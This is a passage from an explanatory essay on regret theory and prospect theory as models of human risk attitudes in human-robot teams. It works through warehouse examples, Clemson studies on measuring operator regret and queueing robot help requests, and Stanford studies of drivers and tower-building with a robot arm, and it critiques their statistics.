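|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | 5% | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Only the $4,000 ticket wins | 15% | +1 | +5 |
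| Only the $3,000 ticket wins | 20% | −0.75 | −2.44 |
| Neither wins | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The $4,000 ticket has a net advantage of about +0.28, so the theory reproduces the reversal. Now suppose that a single number from 1 to 100 decides both tickets. Numbers 1 to 20 pay out on both, and 21 to 25 pay out only on the $3,000 ticket. Each ticket wins as often as before, but the $4,000 ticket can no longer win alone. Its net advantage is

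0.20 × 0.31 − 0.05 × 2.44 ≈ −0.06

and the person switches to the $3,000 ticket. As Herweg and Müller note, regret theory traces the common ratio effect to the way outcomes coincide, and not to the probabilities themselves.

The same reasoning applies to two robots with equal failure rates. An operator who cares about regret needs to know whether the robots fail on the same objects, which a table of failure rates does not show.

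### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose that the next item is equally likely to be glass, metal or cloth, and that three robots have these costs:

| | Glass | Metal | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robot 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each robot costs 0.5 on average and has the same three possible costs with the same probabilities, so a model that values each option by itself treats them as equal. Under regret theory, the worker prefers Robot 1 to Robot 2. Robot 1 does slightly worse on glass and metal, but much better on cloth. Since Q(0.5) = 1 and Q(1) = 5, its net advantage is

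(−1 − 1 + 5) / 3 = +1

By the same calculation, the worker prefers Robot 2 to Robot 3, and Robot 3 to Robot 1. This breaks transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. Most alternatives to expected utility theory satisfy this rule.

The standard objection to circular preferences is the money pump. A worker assigned Robot 2 would pay a little to swap it for Robot 1, pay again for Robot 3 and again for Robot 2, and end up with the same robot and less money. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden (1987) answer this objection by generalising the theory to choices among more than two options. They show that a person with circular pairwise preferences need not keep swapping forever, and that nobody can bankrupt them this way. The example gives some idea of why. When all three robots are available, each has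 an advantage of 1 over one rival and a disadvantage of 1 against the other. If the worker counts both comparisons equally, the robots tie and there is no reason to pay for a swap.

A program that uses regret theory needs a rule for such cases. Without one, its choice depends on the order in which it compares the robots, even though that order has nothing to do with what the worker wants. If it compares Robots 1 and 2 and then tests the winner against Robot 3, it selects Robot 3. If it starts with Robots 2 and 3 and then tests the winner against Robot 1, it selects Robot 1.

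Even a worker who chose in circles might not be avoiding regret. The Q used here can be written as

Q(d) = d × (1 + 4d²)

which is the plain difference multiplied by a weight that grows with its size. The weight could represent regret, but it could also represent attention, if people notice states in which the options differ greatly and neglect the rest. Salience theory, published in 2012, explains choice in this second way, and Herweg and Müller prove that it is a special case of a general form of regret theory. An operator model with a convex Q may therefore predict choices correctly without having identified an emotion.

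### When the forgone outcome stays hidden

Regret theory is easier to tell apart from an attention-based account when people will never learn what the option they rejected would have given them. Not learning this leaves the possible outcomes unchanged, so those outcomes should attract the same attention, but people have less reason to feel regret. *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (Bell, 1983) considers such cases.

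In the warehouse, a worker who lets the robot try always learns how the choice turned out, because they already know what helping would have required, but a worker who steps in learns whether the robot would have succeeded only if someone tests it or the robot displays a reliable estimate.

Q alone does not determine how much this matters. It combines the regret of having chosen the worse option with the pleasure of having chosen the better one, which the theory calls rejoicing. Only this combination affects the choice when both outcomes are revealed, but the proportions of regret and rejoicing matter when one stays hidden. The table shows case B under two assumptions that produce the same Q. In the "hidden" column, the worker feels neither regret nor rejoicing about what they cannot know.

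| Source of the 4d³ term | Robot option | Human option, robot's result revealed | Human option, robot's result hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret only | −0.85 | −1.09 | −0.75 |
| Regret and rejoicing equally | −0.66 | −0.89 | −0.75 |

If the worker expects to learn the robot's result, the robot is ahead by 0.24 in both rows. If the result will stay hidden, a worker who feels only regret switches to human help, which now protects them from bad news, while a worker who feels both regret and disappointment still prefers the robot. So a robot that has learned Q from choices with full feedback may mispredict the same worker when feedback is missing. In case A, the worker chooses human help under either assumption, whether or not the result is revealed.

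The "hidden" column is a simplification, since people can imagine an outcome they never see. But it implies that showing the worker what the robot would have done could change how often the worker asks for help, even if the robot performs the same.

### Responsibility and the next choice

Neither Q nor Bell's penalty depends on who made the decision. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2000), in *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, review studies that compared bad outcomes from a person's own choice with bad outcomes from a random procedure. Participants attributed more regret to the person who had chosen and more disappointment to the person who had no control. If a robot decides by itself whether to call for help, the worker may therefore feel less regret and more disappointment about a broken vase than if they had approved the attempt. A Q based on the worker's own decisions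 would then overstate their regret.

Regret also tends to depend on whether the person acted. Zeelenberg and colleagues describe a 1982 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which two stockbrokers lose the same amount, one by making a trade and the other by deciding not to. Nearly all participants thought the one who traded would feel more regret. If letting the robot proceed is the default, a worker may regret an unnecessary intervention more than an equally bad failure to intervene. The model cannot represent this because it uses only the size of the difference.

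Once the outcome is known, regret and disappointment may affect the next choice differently. Zeelenberg and colleagues report a study of dissatisfied customers in which regret led people to switch providers, while disappointment led them to complain to the provider and tell others about the experience. They also predict that disappointed people will avoid further risks. So after a broken vase, a regretful worker might step in next time, while a disappointed one might report the robot as faulty.

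## Can one operator's regret be measured and built into a robot team?

The warehouse cases used an invented Q, but a robot that chooses for a particular operator needs that operator's own Q, because people differ in how much extra weight they give to large differences. Since 2015, Yue Wang's group at Clemson University has worked on measuring Q in individuals and using it to coordinate robot teams.

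### Why make a robot's decisions less than optimal?

The programme started with search tasks, in which robots with unreliable sensors look for objects and an operator can take over the search. In *Regret-based Bayesian sequential decision-making for human-agent collaborative search tasks*, Wang (2015) first worked out an optimal rule for dividing the work between robots and operator. She then added regret to the rule to get "suboptimal but more human-like decisions". She justified this with research on shared mental models, in which teams with similar models outperformed teams whose models were more accurate but less alike. Wang (2016) continued this work in *Regret-Based Automated Decision-Making Aids for Domain Search Tasks Using Human-Agent Collaborative Teams*.

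Jiang (2017), in *Modeling Human Decision-Making Under Risk Based on Regret-Theory and Fuzzy Logic*, gave a different reason, that the robots act as an extension of their supervisor and so should decide by the supervisor's own criterion. This argument can hold even if the team performs no better, though it leaves open whether a robot ought to share its operator's regret. According to the argument from teamwork, a team does better when its robots use the operator's Q than when they use expected value. An experiment could test this claim, which Jiang and Wang still called a hypothesis in 2018.

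Robots need an operator's regret expressed in numbers before they can use it. Liao's *Quantitative Measures of Regret and Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration* proposed an early framework for measuring regret in search and assembly tasks. *Regret-Based Allocation of Autonomy in Shared Visual Detection for Human–Robot Collaborative Assembly*, by Rahman, Liao and colleagues (2017), addressed assembly.

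### Building Q one point at a time

People can't report their own Q, but they can say which of two options they prefer. Jiang and Wang therefore look for choices in which a participant likes both options equally. At that point, the regret the participant expects from unnecessary help balances the regret they expect from a drop that help would have prevented:

w(p) × Q(h) = (1 − w(p)) × Q(f − h)

where h is the cost of help, f is the cost of a failed pick, p is the robot's chance of success and w(p) is the weight the participant gives to that chance. Rearranging gives

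Q(f − h) = Q(h) × w(p) / (1 − w(p))

so anyone who knows Q at one point can calculate it at another.

Before the test, each participant names an amount of money they would significantly regret losing. Suppose someone says $100, so a cost of $50 counts as 0.5. In the first set of problems, help costs $50 and a failure costs $90. The program changes the robot's chance of success until the two options feel equal to the participant, say at 40%. The scale of Q is arbitrary, so let Q(0.5) be 1. If the participant neither overweights nor underweights probabilities, Q(0.4) is Q(0.5) × 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. In the next set, help costs $40, a failure costs $100, and the options feel equal at 69%. Q(0.6) is then 0.67 × 0.69/0.31, or about 1.5.

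If Q were a straight line through Q(0.5) = 1, the two values would be 0.8 and 1.2, so this participant's Q is convex. Someone who followed expected value would have valued the options equally at 44% and 60%.

Eight sets of problems extend the chain from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and finally 0.9. The cost of a failure stays at $90 or $100, which keeps the range of costs nearly constant.

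The chain uses the answers efficiently, but it also carries errors forward into later points. If the participant had settled on 45% instead of 40% in the first set, Q(0.4) and every later point would come out 23% higher. The participant's w is also unknown in advance, so Jiang and Wang calculate a Q for each candidate w and keep the pair that fits the answers best.

### What participants saw

Participants saw the robot option and the human option on a screen, with bar charts of their costs and probabilities, and were asked which they would choose "economically". They then rated three statements on five-point scales from 0 to 1: that they preferred the robot, that they preferred the human and that they liked both equally. Jiang and Wang borrowed this format from fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong to a category to some degree. A participant could rate "equal" 0.75 and "prefer the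 robot" 0.25, indicating that the options were close to balanced.

People tend to stick too closely to a starting value, so the program approached the balance point from both sides. It might start with a chance of success high enough that the participant clearly preferred the robot and work down, then jump to a low value and work up. It averaged the resulting balance points to get the estimate.

The screen displayed the differences between the two options' outcomes so that participants didn't have to calculate them. Jiang and Wang acknowledged that this could prime people to choose as regret theory predicts, so they moved the comparison to the right-hand margin, which usually attracts less attention. They also displayed each option's expected value because people in pilot tests had tried to calculate it in their heads, but displaying it could push choices away from the theory's predictions.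 They did not test a screen without these aids, so it is unclear how much the display affected the measured Q.

The labels "Robot" and "Human" may have had an effect too. Jiang and Wang kept them because an operator's impression of robots matters in real work. But their equation has no term for that impression, so a participant's distrust of robots would be counted as part of Q or w.

### How well the measured Q predicted choices

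Jiang and Wang tested 14 mechanical engineering graduate students at Clemson and excluded two as outliers, leaving 12. Each student answered 100 problems in about an hour and a half. Jiang and Wang used 80 of these to build the model. The other 20 were a set of ten validation problems that each student answered twice, halfway through and at the end.

| Measure | Average over 12 participants |
|---|---|
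| Model predicted the participant's answer | 76.7% |
| Participant gave the same answer both times | 71.7% |
| Model predicted the answer when the participant was consistent | 91.9% |

Jiang and Wang found no significant difference between the first two figures and concluded that the model predicts people about as well as they repeat themselves. That is a reasonable first result for a method that has to learn a person's preferences in one sitting. But a sample of 12 can easily miss a real difference, and matching a person's consistency is easier than it sounds. Someone who picks the human option at random 80% of the time gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts "human" is right 80% of the time.

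A stricter benchmark is the best possible score for a model that makes one fixed prediction per problem. When a participant answers the same problem in two different ways, that prediction can match at most one of the answers. Since 71.7% of the answers were consistent, the ceiling is 71.7% plus half of the remaining 28.3%, or about 86%. The model scored 76.7%.

The 91.9% excludes every problem on which a participant gave inconsistent answers, and these are probably the close decisions that are hardest to predict. One participant repeated only 30% of their answers, so the model's perfect score for that person covers only three problems.

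Jiang and Wang did not fit a competing model, so it is unclear whether expected value, the noisily rational model or a rule that always predicts the more popular option would have done worse than 76.7% or just as well.

The 80 training problems could not have separated regret from ordinary expected utility anyway. Each of the eight help costs, from 0.1 to 0.8, appears in only one set. Under expected utility, the two options feel equal when

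u(h) = (1 − p) × u(f)

where u is how bad a cost is to the participant. Every balance point therefore fixes u for one help cost, and as long as the answers are orderly, a curve through these values matches all eight balance points exactly. It contains no regret and no probability weighting. The ten validation problems might have told the two theories apart, but only if someone had used both to predict the answers.

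Participants may also have felt little regret, because each received $10 whatever they chose. The measured Q describes how engineering students weighed imagined losses, which may differ from how a warehouse worker weighs the loss of a real vase.

### From one operator to a queue of robots

In *Respect Your Emotion*, Jiang and Wang used the measured model to run a search team of ten simulated robots. Each robot searched a region of 100 cells, and 100 of the 1,000 cells contained an object. At each cell, a robot could accept its own reading or ask the operator, who was always right, to look through its camera. Each missed object or false alarm carried a penalty of 30, and the penalty for asking for help rose with the robot's place in the queue.

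Each robot decided whether to call by the regret calculation, with Q and w taken from one participant in the 2018 experiment. A typical cell shows how this differs from expected value. Suppose the cell has a 10% chance of containing an object, the sensor is right 70% of the time and the robot detects nothing. The chance that it has missed something is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 4.5%

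so accepting the reading costs about 1.4 on average. With help at 1.5, an expected-value robot moves on. Under regret theory, the robot compares paying 1.5 for nothing with saving 28.5. Dividing the costs by 30 and using the Q from the warehouse cases gives

−0.955 × Q(0.05) + 0.045 × Q(0.95) ≈ +0.15

and the robot calls for help, as in case A.

Several robots may call for help at once, so a program at the operator's station queues their requests and rejects those for which the drawbacks of waiting would outweigh the benefit of help. It serves the most urgent robots first. Jiang and Wang use "urgency" to mean how quickly the net advantage of help falls as a robot moves back in the queue.

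Suppose robot A reports an object but has an 80% chance of being wrong, while robot B reports nothing and has a 5% chance of being wrong. With the same Q, moving from first place to second raises the cost of help from 1.5 to 3, which lowers A's net advantage by about 0.46 and B's by 0.08, so A should go first. Under expected value, the move lowers each robot's net advantage by 0.05, so their order doesn't affect the total. A designer could also rank the robots without modelling regret, by simply serving the least certain one first.

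The program fills the queue from the back, because finding the best order by trial would mean checking 3,628,800 possibilities for ten robots. It gives the last place to the robot that would lose least by dropping out of the queue, then the next-to-last place to the one that would lose least by moving back a step, and so on. Requests that arrive later can enter ahead of robots already waiting.

### Did regret improve the search?

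Jiang and Wang compared regret theory with expected value in two conditions. In one, the sensors were right 70% of the time and help cost 1.5 for the first robot in the queue, 3 for the second and so on:

| Good sensors, cheap help | Regret theory | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 100% | 66% |
| Human services | 970 | 349 |
| Average queue length | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Duration in steps | 385 | 168 |

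In the other condition, the sensors were right only half the time, and help cost 10 for the first robot, 20 for the second and so on:

| Poor sensors, costly help | Regret theory | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 15% | 19% |
| Human services | 44 | 134 |
| Average queue length | 0.8 | 1.84 |
| Duration in steps | 58 | 72 |

As regret theory predicts, the same Q made the team risk-averse when helping put little burden on the operator and risk-seeking when the burden was high. Jiang and Wang conclude that this brings "appealing effects" and that an operator would find the decisions more acceptable, because a fresh operator is willing to make an extra effort and a tired one needs to conserve effort.

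The simulation doesn't test that conclusion, because no person took part in it. Fatigue appears only as a larger penalty for requesting help, which also applies to the expected-value team. The parameters came from a single participant, so another operator's Q might have produced a very different number of calls.

The team found every object, but it made 970 calls to the operator for 1,000 cells, which is close to always asking. Since the simulated operator never makes a mistake, a team with no model would also find every object if it asked at every cell.

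The expected-value result is just as easy to reproduce. Suppose a robot calls only when its sensor reports an object. With objects in 10% of the cells, the share of positive readings is

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34%

so the team would call about 340 times and find the 70% of objects that the sensors detect. The simulation gave 349 calls and 66%. This arithmetic is not in the paper, and it assumes that a robot decides after taking its reading. But it suggests that the comparison was largely between asking about everything and asking about positive readings.

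Under the simulation's own scoring, the extra calls probably also cost more than they saved. The regret team made 621 more calls and found 34 more objects, or about 18 extra calls per additional object. If every call had cost the minimum of 1.5, each additional object would have cost about 27, slightly less than the 30 charged for a miss. At the cost for second place in the queue, each would have cost about 55. Five robots were waiting on average, so many calls must have cost more than the minimum, which probably pushed the cost per additional object above 30.

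This is unsurprising, since a rule that minimises average cost will generally do well on average cost. The regret team looks better because the tables report objects found but not total cost. A designer who considers 66% too low could make expected-value robots call more often by raising the cost assigned to a miss. As with the price of breakages in the warehouse, though, this would not also reproduce the risk-taking of the second condition.

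The choice of measure matters even more in the second condition. A sensor that is right half the time adds no information, so about nine in ten positive readings are false alarms. Each false alarm carries the same penalty as a missed object, and catching them is probably most of the operator's work, but the table omits them. Jiang and Wang defend the regret team's reluctance to call for help by saying that it would have improved accuracy only slightly, but the operator was still perfect while the robots were guessing.

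A robot that visits one cell per step needs 100 steps to cover its region, but the searches ended after 58 and 72 steps with most objects still missing. The robots were given the number of objects and were meant to stop once they had found them all. They may have counted false alarms towards that total and stopped too early, though Jiang and Wang do not explain the short runs. Jiang and Wang also generated the sensor readings only once and reused them for both models, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how much the results would vary from one search to another.

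### From one participant to three

In *Risk-aware Decision-making in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search*, Jiang and Wang (2022) returned to the queue and proved that, under their extended regret theory, finding the best order becomes a sorting problem, which computers solve quickly even for long lists. They also simplified the choice of how many robots to admit to the queue. Whether or not the theory describes real operators, this is a clear advance on the 2019 method, which only approximated the best order.

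There was less new evidence about operators. The human data came from three participants in an earlier study, *A personalized computational model for human-like automated decision-making* (2021), in which Jiang and Wang developed the part of the approach that models individuals. The 2022 comparison with expected value was again done in simulation and again favoured the human-like model.

The 2022 paper mainly uses a newer term, "risk-awareness", which covers how people perceive risks and how willing they are to take them. This is arguably a better name for what the model captures, since a convex Q need not come from regret.

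The group planned experiments on both regret and its other main subject, an operator's trust in robots, according to the summary of its National Science Foundation grant on Grantome. The experiments would involve people, a team of different robots and a humanoid manufacturing robot. Clemson University's *Computational Human-Robot Trust Models* reports robot experiments in which people accepted trust-based designs better than conventional optimal ones. For the regret-based aids, it describes the framework and its purpose but no comparable result.

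Other groups have studied several robots sharing one operator, but without measuring regret. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, Costen, Gautier and colleagues attribute the operator's mistakes to hidden factors such as attention and skill. The Clemson team's work has an obvious gap here. A person who answers 970 calls will presumably get tired and start to miss objects, but the team's simulated operator never did.

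*Mitigating Over-Assistance in Teleoperated Mobile Robots via Human-Centered Shared Autonomy* (2025) offers some evidence that regret theory can be useful in a working system. It describes a robot that helps a person steer it remotely. The robot predicts the person's behaviour with the noisily rational model and uses a mechanism based on regret theory to detect when that model no longer fits, for instance because the person is heading for a goal the robot's model doesn't include. It then adjusts its help. In experiments, conflicts over control fell by 35% when the goal was missing from the robot's model and by 19% when an obstacle was missing. However, the gain came from detecting failed predictions, which does not require measuring how much regret the operator feels.

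### Preferences that change during deliberation

A fixed Q and w give the same answer whenever a problem is repeated, but participants in the 2018 experiment changed more than a quarter of their answers. *Decision Field Theory for Human-Multi-robot Collaboration* (Mbagna Nanko, 2025), a master's thesis that Wang supervised, uses a theory in which a person's preference fluctuates while they decide.

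In a simplified version of decision field theory, the person's attention moves between the possible outcomes, and a running total tracks which option they favour. In case A, the robot fails one time in ten and help costs 0.15. The total moves 0.15 towards the robot each time the worker thinks of the robot succeeding, and 0.85 towards help each time they think of a drop. The worker decides as soon as the total reaches 0.4 in either direction.

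The worker lets the robot try only when the first three thoughts are all about success. If one thought in ten is about a drop, this happens 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. A worker in a hurry who acts on the first thought would let the robot try 90% of the time. If a recent breakage makes the worker think about drops twice as often, an unhurried worker would let the robot try only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time, although the costs and the odds have not changed.

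The noisily rational model also allows for changing answers, but it does not describe what happens between seeing the options and choosing one. Johnson and Busemeyer, in *Decision making under risk and uncertainty*, distinguish computational approaches, which model the cognitive and emotional processes behind a choice, from theories such as regret theory, which describe preferences algebraically. A process model can represent emotion through its effect on attention, since a frightened person may dwell on the drop. But a warning label could direct attention there just as well and produce the same running total.

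Mbagna Nanko uses machine learning to find the theory's parameters, so that a robot can adapt its decisions to how a person's preferences develop. Applications include pairing people with robots in manufacturing warehouses and bounding overwatch, which the Automotive Research Center's *Trust-based Symbolic Motion and Task Planning for Multi-robot Bounding Overwatch* describes as a military tactic in which some team members keep watch while others advance to cover. Mbagna Nanko reports that experiments validated the use of trust, risk attitudes and adaptive decision-making in human-robot interaction, but says only that the approach "may potentially enhance" the robots' awareness and flexibility. The approach seems best suited to settings like overwatch, where an operator under fire has little time to deliberate and, in a model that ignores time, a hurried choice could look like a preference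 for risk.

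## Does a robot work better with people when it expects them to depart from expected value?

The main alternative to a regret model is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. It accounts for both risk-averse and risk-seeking choices without referring to any emotion. Researchers have also had people work alongside a robot that uses prospect theory, which they have not yet done with regret theory.

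### How prospect theory changes outcomes and odds

Prospect theory measures every outcome from a reference point, often the person's current situation. Anything better is a gain and anything worse is a loss. Kwon and colleagues write the value of an outcome R as

v(R) = R^α for gains

v(R) = −λ × (−R)^β for losses

The exponents α and β lie between 0 and 1, so each further dollar counts for less than the one before. The factor λ sets how heavily losses count compared with gains, and a value above 1 represents loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates are 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates for some of its simulated users. A person with these values turns down an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20, because the win is worth 20 to them and the loss −31.

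The theory also replaces each probability p with a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses, another exponent, δ, takes the place of γ. The 1992 estimates are 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ, which give these weights:

| Stated chance | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 20% | 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 80% | 61% | 67% |
| 95% | 79% | 85% |

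In cumulative prospect theory, people give small chances too much weight and large ones too little. The theory is called "cumulative" because it weights the combined chances of outcomes, starting from the most extreme. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of breaking a vase and a 10% chance of scratching it. The break is the worst outcome, so it gets the full weight of a 10% chance, which is 17%. The combined chance of damage is 20%, so the scratch gets the weight of a 20% chance minus the weight of a 10% chance, or about 9%. The theory therefore gives extra weight to extreme outcomes, even when all the outcomes are equally likely.

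To predict a choice, Kwon and colleagues multiply each value by its weight, add up the results and use the total instead of the expected reward in the noisily rational formula. An option with a lower expected value can have the higher total, so the model can predict that most people will choose it.

### Drivers at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues first compared the two models in an online survey of 30 people. Participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some questions stated the percentage, some reported that 19 of 380 earlier cars had met a red light, and some gave no figure. Participants had either eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked.

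Most participants stopped in every condition. Stopping was the better choice when the chance of a $500 ticket was 95%, but accelerating was better when it was 5%, because the ticket then costs only $25 on average. Prospect theory can explain some of this caution. With its 1992 estimates, a 5% chance of a $500 ticket feels as bad as losing about $41 for certain, so a person would still stop if the fine for being late were between $25 and $41.

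Kwon and colleagues scored each model by how far its predicted shares of choices were from the actual ones, using the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so lower scores are better. The prospect-theory model did significantly better, averaging −5.7 against −3.3 for the noisily rational model (t(239) = −11.5, p < .001). All of the advantage came from the 5% condition (t(119) = −17.3, p < .001). At 95% the models did about equally well (t(119) = 0.42, p = .67).

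These cautious drivers are the opposite of the risk-seeking driver in Kwon and colleagues' opening example. If a self-driving car wrongly expects a cautious driver to accelerate, it waits unnecessarily and loses a few seconds. Wrongly expecting a driver not to accelerate is the dangerous mistake, and Kwon and colleagues used simulated choices for that case. The prospect-theory model fitted those choices better too, but simulated choices do not show how often real drivers take the risk.

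### A robot arm and two towers

In the next task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower took more work, never fell and earned 20 points. An unstable one took less work and earned 105 points if it stayed up, but 80% of the time it collapsed and earned nothing.

Kwon and colleagues showed 50 people online five videos of a stable tower and five of an unstable one, then asked which they would build. The stable tower stood in all five videos and the unstable tower in one. A large majority chose the stable tower; Stanford AI Lab's *modeling risky humans* reports that 84% did in preliminary studies. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7 and the noisily rational model −1.3 (t(29) = −13.1, p < .001).

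Ten people from Stanford University then built towers with the arm. Each did five practice rounds with the robot using each human model, then one recorded round with each. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. With the noisily rational model, the robot predicted the unstable tower and reached for a cup to build it, often got in the person's way and had to plan a new movement. With the prospect-theory model, it predicted the stable tower and picked up a cup that helped.

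| Measure | Result for the prospect-theory robot |
|---|---|
| Time to finish the tower | Shorter, t(9) = 2.89, p < .05 |
| Distance the arm travelled | Shorter, t(9) = 2.24, reported as p < .05 |
| Participants felt the team was efficient | Higher, t(9) = 3.01, p < .05 |
| Participants preferred working with it | Higher, t(9) = 2.09, p < .07 |
| Enjoyment, feeling understood, prediction of cups, anticipation of behaviour | Higher, but not significant |

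Kwon and colleagues use the distance the arm travels as an indirect indicator of safety, because the arm travels farther when it has to replan after interfering. The evidence for a difference in distance is weaker than it appears in the table. With ten people, t = 2.24 gives p ≈ .052 in a two-sided test, the kind that matches the figure reported for preference, and about .03 in a one-sided test. The time saving is better supported, and participants noticed it. One complained that a robot had chosen the same action as they had, "which increased time".

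### A difference of one point

The unstable tower was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, and the stable tower was worth a certain 20. The choice that Kwon and colleagues call suboptimal was therefore worse by one point. If a participant put the chance of the unstable tower standing at 19% instead of 20%, the stable tower had the higher expected value. Neither five videos nor a few practice rounds can convey a probability that precisely. Someone who tried the unstable tower five times had about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it stand.

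Kwon and colleagues conclude that people mainly depart from expected value when the options are close. In a separate check of the driving task, one option was far better, and participants chose it 93% of the time. Close choices still matter to a robot, because two arms reaching for the same cup will collide however few points the person gave up. But a robot that knows the choice is close could also wait a moment to see which cup the person takes.

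The model scores are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest, because Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they used to fit them. The noisily rational model scored −1.3, roughly what a coin toss would score if 84% chose the stable tower. This is expected, because the model cannot favour the worse option. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7, which means it matched the observed share to within about one percentage point. For a choice between gains, the fitting procedure could adjust α, γ and θ to match that single share. The significance tests also appear to compare 30 sampled sets of model parameters rather than people, since the survey had 50 participants and the test has 29 degrees of freedom. If so, a tiny p-value shows that the fitting procedure gives stable results, but it is little evidence of how well the model would predict the next 50 people's choices.

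Prospect theory would have predicted the wrong tower if its parameters had not been fitted. Under the 1992 estimates, the unstable tower is worth about 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, mainly because a 20% chance of winning gets a weight of 26%. If α falls below about 0.81, the preference reverses. The theory can therefore fit either majority, and the robot needed data about people's choices to predict which one would occur. A robot that expected people to do what most had done before would have reached for the same cup. The laboratory study shows that a correct expectation saves time, but it did not test whether prospect theory is the best way to form one.

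Prospect theory does better in a small study in the appendix, where 17 people played two timed maze games. Each maze had two versions with different rewards, and players had a 95% chance of being in one and a 5% chance of being in the other. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's route through one game and tested them on the other. The prospect-theory model predicted the new routes better (p < .05).

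In the test maze, 12 of the 17 players gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 points on average. Fifteen avoided a route with a 5% chance of losing 10 points, although it yielded slightly more on average than the safe route. Overweighting small chances explains both results, and the 1992 estimates would have been right here without any fitting. Under those estimates, the gamble for 25 points is worth about 2.2 and the sure 2 points are worth 1.8.

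Apart from the maze, all the tasks involved a single decision, which Kwon and colleagues call a limitation. They also warn that a model with more parameters can overfit when data is scarce, and that the robot must know the rewards and probabilities the person faces. Tung and colleagues illustrate the overfitting problem with simulations in which a program inferred artificial users' preferences from their choices. A learner based on prospect theory did substantially better than a simpler learner when the users followed that theory, but worse when they followed expected utility. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

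### When the robot assumes the wrong attitude to risk

People respond to risk differently, so a robot may do better to learn its partner's attitude to risk than to assume an average one. Smith and Zhang (2025, *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*) found in simulation that an agent that inferred its partner's attitude coordinated better than one that assumed a rational partner.

They also ran a study with people, summarised in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Thirty-eight participants each played seven games in which they and a robot had to pursue a target together and could run into penalties. The robot used a policy for either a risk-averse or a risk-seeking partner, which sometimes didn't match the participant. When it didn't match, teams earned less, completed fewer tasks and took longer.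 Participants also rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust declined as play went on. The mismatch also led teams with a risk-averse person to take more risks and teams with a risk-seeking person to take fewer, contrary to what the person wanted.

This is a useful warning, because a robot that personalises its model of a person can do harm if that model is wrong. But the study had no robot that assumed people follow expected value, so it cannot show whether modelling risk attitudes works better than ignoring them. Smith and Zhang also induced the risk attitudes, by telling some participants that a large penalty was likely and others that a small penalty was unlikely. Someone who avoids a large and likely penalty may just be following expected value. They excluded eight participants who did not behave as intended, so the results describe only people on whom the manipulation worked.

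In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a choice similar to the warehouse one. Ten people held the handle of a robot that would either help them reach a target or push them sideways. A screen showed the chance of a push, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants could relax and trust the robot, or brace in advance, which took effort but protected them.

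Five of the ten participants braced almost regardless of the odds. One explained, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance". The others braced more often as the risk rose. When the risk was 10%, they typically braced in fewer than 10% of trials, and when it was 90%, more than half of them braced in more than 90% of trials. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a distorted perception of probability, broadly consistent with prospect theory. The usual distortion is the opposite, though, with people giving small chances too much weight.

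The noisily rational model can produce the same pattern with undistorted probabilities. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, and the effort of bracing subtracts 1. With θ = 4, a person braces 4% of the time when the risk is 10% and 96% of the time when it is 90%, because the effort isn't worthwhile at low risk and clearly is at high risk. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that logistic regression, a standard statistical curve, fitted the choices about as well as prospect theory, and that the estimated probability weights changed considerably with the starting values of the fit. With ten participants, the clearest result is how much people differed, and a robot designed for the average participant would have suited neither group.

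### The same predictions without an emotion

Even if prospect theory clearly outperformed the noisily rational model, the role of emotion would remain unclear, because prospect theory makes much the same predictions as regret theory in the warehouse. The table shows the most a worker would pay for help in each case, with a failed pick costing 1. The regret column uses the invented Q from the earlier cases, and the prospect-theory column uses the 1992 estimates.

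| | Robot option's average cost | Regret theory | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: fails 1 time in 10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Case B: fails 8 times in 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Both theories predict the same switch from caution to risk-taking. The switch comes from how the worker weights probabilities, and a person could misjudge a small chance out of dread, inattention or unfamiliarity with percentages. Loss aversion does not contribute, because every outcome in the warehouse is a loss and λ multiplies them all equally.

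The tower choice is no easier to trace to a feeling. Under regret theory with a convex Q, a builder who will learn how both towers would have fared prefers the unstable one, since missing 85 extra points is the larger regret. But a builder who chooses the stable tower never finds out whether the unstable one would have stood, so someone who wants to avoid regret has a reason to choose the stable tower. Bell's disappointment penalty also favours the stable tower for any k above about 0.06, as does a slightly pessimistic estimate of the odds without any emotion.

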